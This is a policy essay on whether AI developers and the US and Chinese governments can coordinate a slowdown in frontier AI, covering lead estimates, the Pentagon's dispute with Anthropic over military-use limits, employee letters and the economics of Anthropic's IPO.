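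Cheating is also less tempting for a company. If Google secretly broke an agreement and launched a better model three months early, it would win customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would see the model and could respond within weeks. A government might use a secret model to break into its rival's military networks, and the rival might never find out. A government that feared this could race even if it did not want to cheat.

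States have more power than industry bodies to compel cooperation and to punish those who don't cooperate. A private body can't make Meta join, but Congress can, and a slowdown ordered by law would avoid the antitrust problem. States can also impose heavier penalties on each other than any industry body can impose on its members, though these are expensive to use. China has threatened countermeasures over American chip rules, and it supplies gallium, germanium and antimony that American industry needs. But a government that uses such penalties in every trade dispute has fewer left to enforce an agreement on AI.

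A deal between two governments would require each to make its own developers comply, so it may not be simpler than one among five companies. If Trump promised Xi a limit on training runs, he would need a law or the voluntary support of five companies, one of which opposed a joint slowdown in September. A working agreement among the Western companies would therefore make an American promise to China more believable. An agreement with China would remove the companies' best reason not to slow down.

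### Who should go first?

Amodei wants the democracies to coordinate first and then approach China, while "holding the line on export controls". He wants to keep the controls because he thinks a larger lead gives the democracies more time to be careful. He has also praised the White House for agreeing on the incident channel. The United States and China agreed on that channel before the Western developers had agreed on any limit, so warnings about accidents evidently don't have to wait for the democracies to coordinate.

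The controls have continued to tighten. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

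Many in China see Amodei's plan as containment. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". He also says Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", though Xi's public remarks in September and November were much milder.

Others think that any Western slowdown without China would give away the lead. Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bessent argues more specifically that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against dangerous uses of Chinese AI. Both views depend on how far ahead the Americans are.

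### How large is the lead?

Officials and commentators often describe the gap with China without measuring it. Alberto says China is "too far behind" for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance, but gives no figure. When Bessent said China was "probably many years behind", he was talking about chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

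Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate is almost a year old and covers only models that companies have released. The real gap may be wider if American companies keep stronger models for internal use, or if Chinese models, some of which are trained on the outputs of American ones, do better on standard tests than in real work.

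Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers, who continue at their current pace. The table shows how much of that lead different slowdowns would use up if every American developer took part.

| Slowdown | Progress lost | Share of a seven-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks' delay, like Anthropic's | 1.5 months | About a fifth |
| Half speed for a year | 6 months | Six-sevenths |
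| Full stop for a year | 12 months | All of it, and five months more |

The objection that a slowdown gives away the lead is therefore strong against a year-long pause, but weak against a delay of a few weeks. If the lead were only four months, though, even six weeks would use up more than a third of it. The loss is probably smaller than the table shows, because Chinese developers learn from American models and research and might slow down too if there were less to copy.

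These figures are also a problem for Amodei. He sees great value in one or two extra years of alignment work, but wants no slowdown longer than the democracies' lead. With a seven-month lead, the democracies could get only about half of even one extra year on their own. The rest would require an agreement with China or export controls that made the lead much longer.

The two routes conflict to some extent. In the two-team model of the race, safety equals lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 give 0.2. If export controls raised the lead to 0.15 but antagonized China enough to raise enmity to 0.9, safety would fall to 0.17. If enmity rose only to 0.6, safety would improve to 0.25. The model cannot be used to determine which increase in enmity is more realistic, but it shows why a longer lead can leave everyone less safe if the methods used to get it cause enough resentment.

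The Chinese complaint also has some merit. Amodei's plan combines a Western slowdown with tighter controls, which would let the United States be more careful without losing its position. Chinese developers would give up growth to make that possible, and the plan offers them little in return. If China really is behind, though, the slowdown alone would help it catch up rather than contain it.

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship currently allows. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but he adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. The lead could therefore help start talks with China, even if the controls that protect the lead make an agreement harder.

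Chinese experts and Western AI leaders agree more on standards than on pace. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese experts rejected the latest appeals from Amodei and Altman to slow down but favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most but accepted limits on systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a national institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation, which Amodei has also suggested as a model. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said recursive self-improvement had already begun, and he wanted people to monitor models continuously rather than slow development.

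## Whether growing capability makes cooperation easier or harder

Optimists expect the leading Western developers to cooperate more as AI systems grow more capable, because every developer will fear an accident. Pessimists expect developers to show less restraint, because each will fear falling behind the others. Both sides can cite events from 2026 as evidence, sometimes the same events.

### Danger that everyone can see

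Some researchers inside the companies hope that obvious danger will bring rivals together. Matthew Rahtz, who works on capability tests at Google, commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026. He wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock and that avoiding catastrophe would take "much, much better coordination".

If this is right, alarming evidence should change what executives do as well as what they say. Amodei is the clearest example. In January 2026 he criticised some earlier campaigners, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, for demanding extreme action without enough evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concluded that Amodei was still committed to racing because others would go ahead regardless. Eight months later Amodei asked the industry to slow down, citing the Hugging Face attack as one reason. In November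 Anthropic delayed training its next model.

Evidence of danger can change a company's behaviour, but so far it has led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause separately rather than together. Mowshowitz also writes that people treat each year without a catastrophe as proof that the warnings were overblown, which weakens the optimists' case. A near miss might therefore frighten one company and reassure another.

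### A small number of companies

Alberto argues from revenue and benchmark scores that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier and that other developers will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, an agreement should be easier to reach and to check, because each company would have only one other to watch. Among five companies there are ten pairs, and distrust within any pair could break the agreement. In most of the formal models of the race, danger also rises with the number of competitors.

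The number of companies that have to agree to a slowdown depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps delay by six weeks on their own. For a six-month delay, they would also need agreement from every developer less than six months behind them, which probably includes Google. A one-year delay would require the Chinese developers to agree too, since they trailed the best American models by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's estimate. Having only two leaders therefore helps most with short delays, which are also the easiest to accept without an agreement.

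### The race to the top

Amodei's own argument for optimism is what he calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei explains that he does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He means that a company shows a careful practice to be workable, and its rivals then come under pressure to match it. The pressure can come in several ways:

- **Research.** Anthropic publishes a safety technique, and other companies can use it without having to develop it themselves.
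- **Recruitment.** Candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice and tell the companies they turned down.
- **Customers and journalists.** They sometimes start asking other developers for the same practice.
- **Public reports.** A detailed account of one company's risks helps the public to judge the rest of the industry.

Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because companies respond to these pressures without central direction. They don't have to trust or inspect each other, or ask for an antitrust waiver. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers his mechanism a powerful way to counteract it.

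The mechanism should work well for practices that are easy to see and demand little of a company. Amodei's view would have stronger support if rivals copied a demanding practice without pressure from a law or a scandal, and kept it when it began to hurt them. The record falls short of that. Rivals wrote safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI has only partly matched the access Anthropic gives embedded evaluators.

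Mowshowitz likes the recruitment tactic but sees a weakness in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to seem a good cultural fit, so they may praise a safety practice that didn't affect their choice. The companies they turn down would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice. That mistake could still lead those companies to adopt it, though the effect would probably last only until someone checked what recruits care about.

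There is less evidence that customers reward safety. Anthropic had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But much of its revenue comes from people who use its models to write code (Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*), and they may have chosen Claude because they think it writes better code, not because they think it is safer. If large customers left a developer after an accident, that would be stronger evidence that they care about safety.

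### The Defense Department's demand

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressured the leading developers to drop limits on military use of their AI. The dispute was about how the government may use AI, not how fast companies develop it, but it tested whether companies adopt each other's good practices even when doing so hurts their business, and whether employees can get their companies to act together.

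The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person authorising it. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

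On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Hegseth said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

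Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused to supply Claude without limits. The label is meant for hostile suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. The court later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

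Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

### What OpenAI and Google did

On the day of the deadline, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, as reported in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Altman had already been negotiating the agreement when he expressed support for the limits earlier that week, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site relaying a report in The Atlantic.

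OpenAI maintains it kept the limits. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company. It also told officials that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

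Amodei didn't believe the limits had survived. In a memo to his staff, which the press later obtained, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". A contract that prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal adds nothing to a promise to allow all lawful uses.

Google signed an agreement for classified work on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It allows use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Next Web described the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as advisory, and added that the government can request changes to the safety settings. In February, however,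 Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

| Company | Stated position on the two uses | What it did | Known response from staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Would not allow either | Refused, lost military business and sued | Workers at rival companies supported it |
| OpenAI | Said it shared Anthropic's limits | Signed on 27 February | 93 had signed a joint letter by 28 February; a senior manager resigned |
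| Google | Opposed both without appropriate human oversight | Signed on 27 April | 573 had signed the joint letter by 28 February; more than 580 signed another in April |
| xAI | Not known | Agreed before Google did | Not known |

The department had a strong position because it needed only one willing supplier. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had each been 80% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance of all three refusing would have been only 51%. Altman's statement of support did little to help Anthropic because he had not promised to turn down a contract. A firm promise from all three companies would have helped more, but a joint refusal to sell could have led to an antitrust case and brought them the same punishment as Anthropic.

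OpenAI's decision has a reasonable defence. If it had refused, xAI would still have supplied the department, perhaps with fewer limits. By signing, OpenAI could at least try to obtain terms that others might share. But any company can use this argument to accept what a more careful rival has turned down, which makes that rival easier to replace.

### How much power employees have

Optimists also put hope in employees, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a rival. In this dispute, employees of different companies organised together. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on an open letter from Google and OpenAI workers, and the total rose to 666 by 28 February and nearly 900 by 10 March. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signatories asked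 their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse together.

The employees also wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position. Workers from rival companies then filed a brief in the court case in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement, according to Fortune (2026).

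None of this stopped the agreements. Google signed within about a day of receiving its employees' second letter. In 2018, a staff revolt had led Google not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military, as Fortune recalled. The outcome was likely different this time because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to the department's terms, so Google would have lost business by refusing without keeping AI from the military. Employees would probably have more power over a decision that depended on their own work, such as whether to start a risky training run. Mass resignations would be a better test of that power than letters, which a company can ignore with few consequences.

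### The cost of refusing

Anthropic's refusal cost it less than it had feared. It had told the court that the government's ban could reduce its revenue by billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A judge suspended the ban in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, a tiny part of its sales, and its total revenue kept growing rapidly during the dispute.

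But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" a product, even with good intentions. The judges held, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

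The ruling does not bar Anthropic from all federal work, but a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous tasks now risks losing defence contracts as well as any customers who prefer a more obedient model. This makes a race to the top on safety harder wherever the government is a major buyer.

### Whether a leader could break away

Leads among AI developers have been short so far, though many pessimists expect the prize for leading to grow until no company will risk losing it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that models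 typically held it for about seven weeks.

Sometimes the company that holds the record breaks it. Globaia, a dashboard based on Epoch's data, counts only 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another, or roughly once every three months since GPT-4 lost the lead. The two counts may not match exactly, because they end at different dates and because, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes, Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November 2026.

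Short leads are a reason for optimism about cooperation, because a company that falls behind has a good chance of catching up. But a company can also lose its lead quickly. Anthropic's six-week delay lasted almost as long as a typical model stays at the top.

Self-improvement could make even a short lead valuable. If it cut capability's doubling time from a year to a month, a company seven weeks ahead would go from being about 1.1 times as capable as its rival to about three times as capable. A company could therefore become less willing to wait even if the gap in weeks did not grow.

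The companies' own measures of this process are hard to interpret. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. How much this speeds up AI development depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming is half the work on a new model and AI does 90% of it instantly, the remaining 55% of the work still takes as long as before, so the company goes at most 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. If programming is only 30% of the work, the limit is about 1.4 times.

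METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is more useful because outsiders made it with access to internal records. A company's internal estimates can be too high or too low, and the company has reasons to publish impressive ones when it is selling shares or asking for regulation.

The short leads on Epoch's index are evidence that no developer has pulled away so far, but they are not strong evidence about the future. Much of the record predates the acceleration that METR measured between August and October 2026. The index also covers models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research could pull away while the public scores stayed close.

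### Followers who do not wait

Another pessimistic argument is that when the leaders hold back, they mainly help companies that are slightly behind. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models were only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities (*Data Insights*).

If all five leading Western developers agreed to keep a new model private because it could break into hospital networks, criminals could still download a similar one about half a year later, assuming the gap between private and open-weight models stayed the same. Hospitals could use the delay to repair their systems. But extending the agreement would add little protection against hackers unless developers of open-weight models joined it.

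Both sides can cite this figure. Six months is much longer than any delay OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have adopted in 2026, so neither has yet come close to giving up its lead over open-weight developers. But it is shorter than the one or two extra years Amodei would like for safety research. In a comment on the employees' statement, Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, worried that international competition would make margins for error "increasingly small".

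### Shareholders who paid for growth

Anthropic's stock-market listing gave it many new owners who expect it to grow. It priced the shares above its target range of $70 to $78 and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing on record. Private buyers added $26 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation was more than 18 times annual revenue at the October rate, which makes sense only if revenue keeps rising quickly.

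| Measure of Anthropic's business | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter |
| Annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | $71 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of October 2026 | $81 billion |
| Commitments for computing and infrastructure | About $900.9 billion |

The quarterly figures come from Head Topics and Khaleej Times, and the rest from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The total commitments are much larger than the $567 billion reported elsewhere for computing capacity, perhaps because they include other infrastructure. At October's rate, Anthropic would need about 11 years of revenue to cover the total commitments.

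A rough calculation shows what shareholders could lose. In October Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion. If growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the same pace, annualised revenue would stay about $14 billion lower than without the pause, a loss of a little over $1 billion in revenue a month. This probably overstates the cost of Anthropic's actual delay, because that delay affects only its next model.

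The people who would have to approve a slowdown also now have much more money to lose. Amodei owned 1.3% of Anthropic, worth $19.8 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $2 billion on paper. Stock options, restricted stock and similar securities account for roughly $400 billion of the company's valuation. Employees presumably hold much of this, which could make them less eager to push for a delay.

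Yet investors knew Anthropic might put safety ahead of profit. In its prospectus, the company warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, disclosed a delay in training, and left control with its founders and a trust. Investors still sought nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, and the shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amodei said that day that the money strengthened the company's "resolve to do the right thing".

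Shareholders may be less patient when growth slows. Computing costs are rising, and in the third quarter Anthropic earned less revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. Armina Rosenberg, a fund manager quoted by Khaleej Times, expects Anthropic's public results to be one of the clearest tests of whether the economics of AI are holding up. Investors will see from regular results what a slowdown costs, but the same results could help rivals check whether Anthropic has slowed down.

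### Forecasts

In September 2026, Alberto wrote "I guess it ain't happening" about Amodei's plan, because Trump and Xi both opposed it. No coordinated slowdown had followed by early December. But his forecast was mainly about governments, and the companies could still cooperate on testing or standards without a slowdown.

The employees' letters are a poor substitute for a survey. The signers of the July statement were self-selected, and the statement contained no prediction about whether companies would slow down. Leo Gao's comment that no developer will stop alone is closer to a forecast, but it does not address whether several might stop together. None of these writers gave a probability.

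### Disagreements about facts

Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about values and acceptable risk. Mowshowitz, for example, would not be satisfied if every company adopted Anthropic's standards. But the two sides also disagree about how the industry works.

| Question | What optimists tend to believe | What pessimists tend to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can one developer break away? | Rivals will keep catching up within weeks or months | A developer whose AI does most of its research could pull ahead, perhaps in secret |
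| How many developers must take part? | The two or three at the front | Everyone who could catch up during the slowdown |
| Why do companies copy safety practices? | Recruits, customers and the public reward them | The practices are cheap, and companies weaken them when they become costly |
| Can employees change a company's decisions? | Yes, because skilled researchers are hard to replace | Not when a rival is ready to take the business |
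| Will shareholders accept a delay? | They bought Anthropic's shares despite its warnings | They will accept one only while revenue is growing fast |
| Did OpenAI's military contract preserve the limits that Anthropic defended? | Yes, and OpenAI asked for other companies to get the same terms | No, because the contract's protections are weaker than OpenAI claims |
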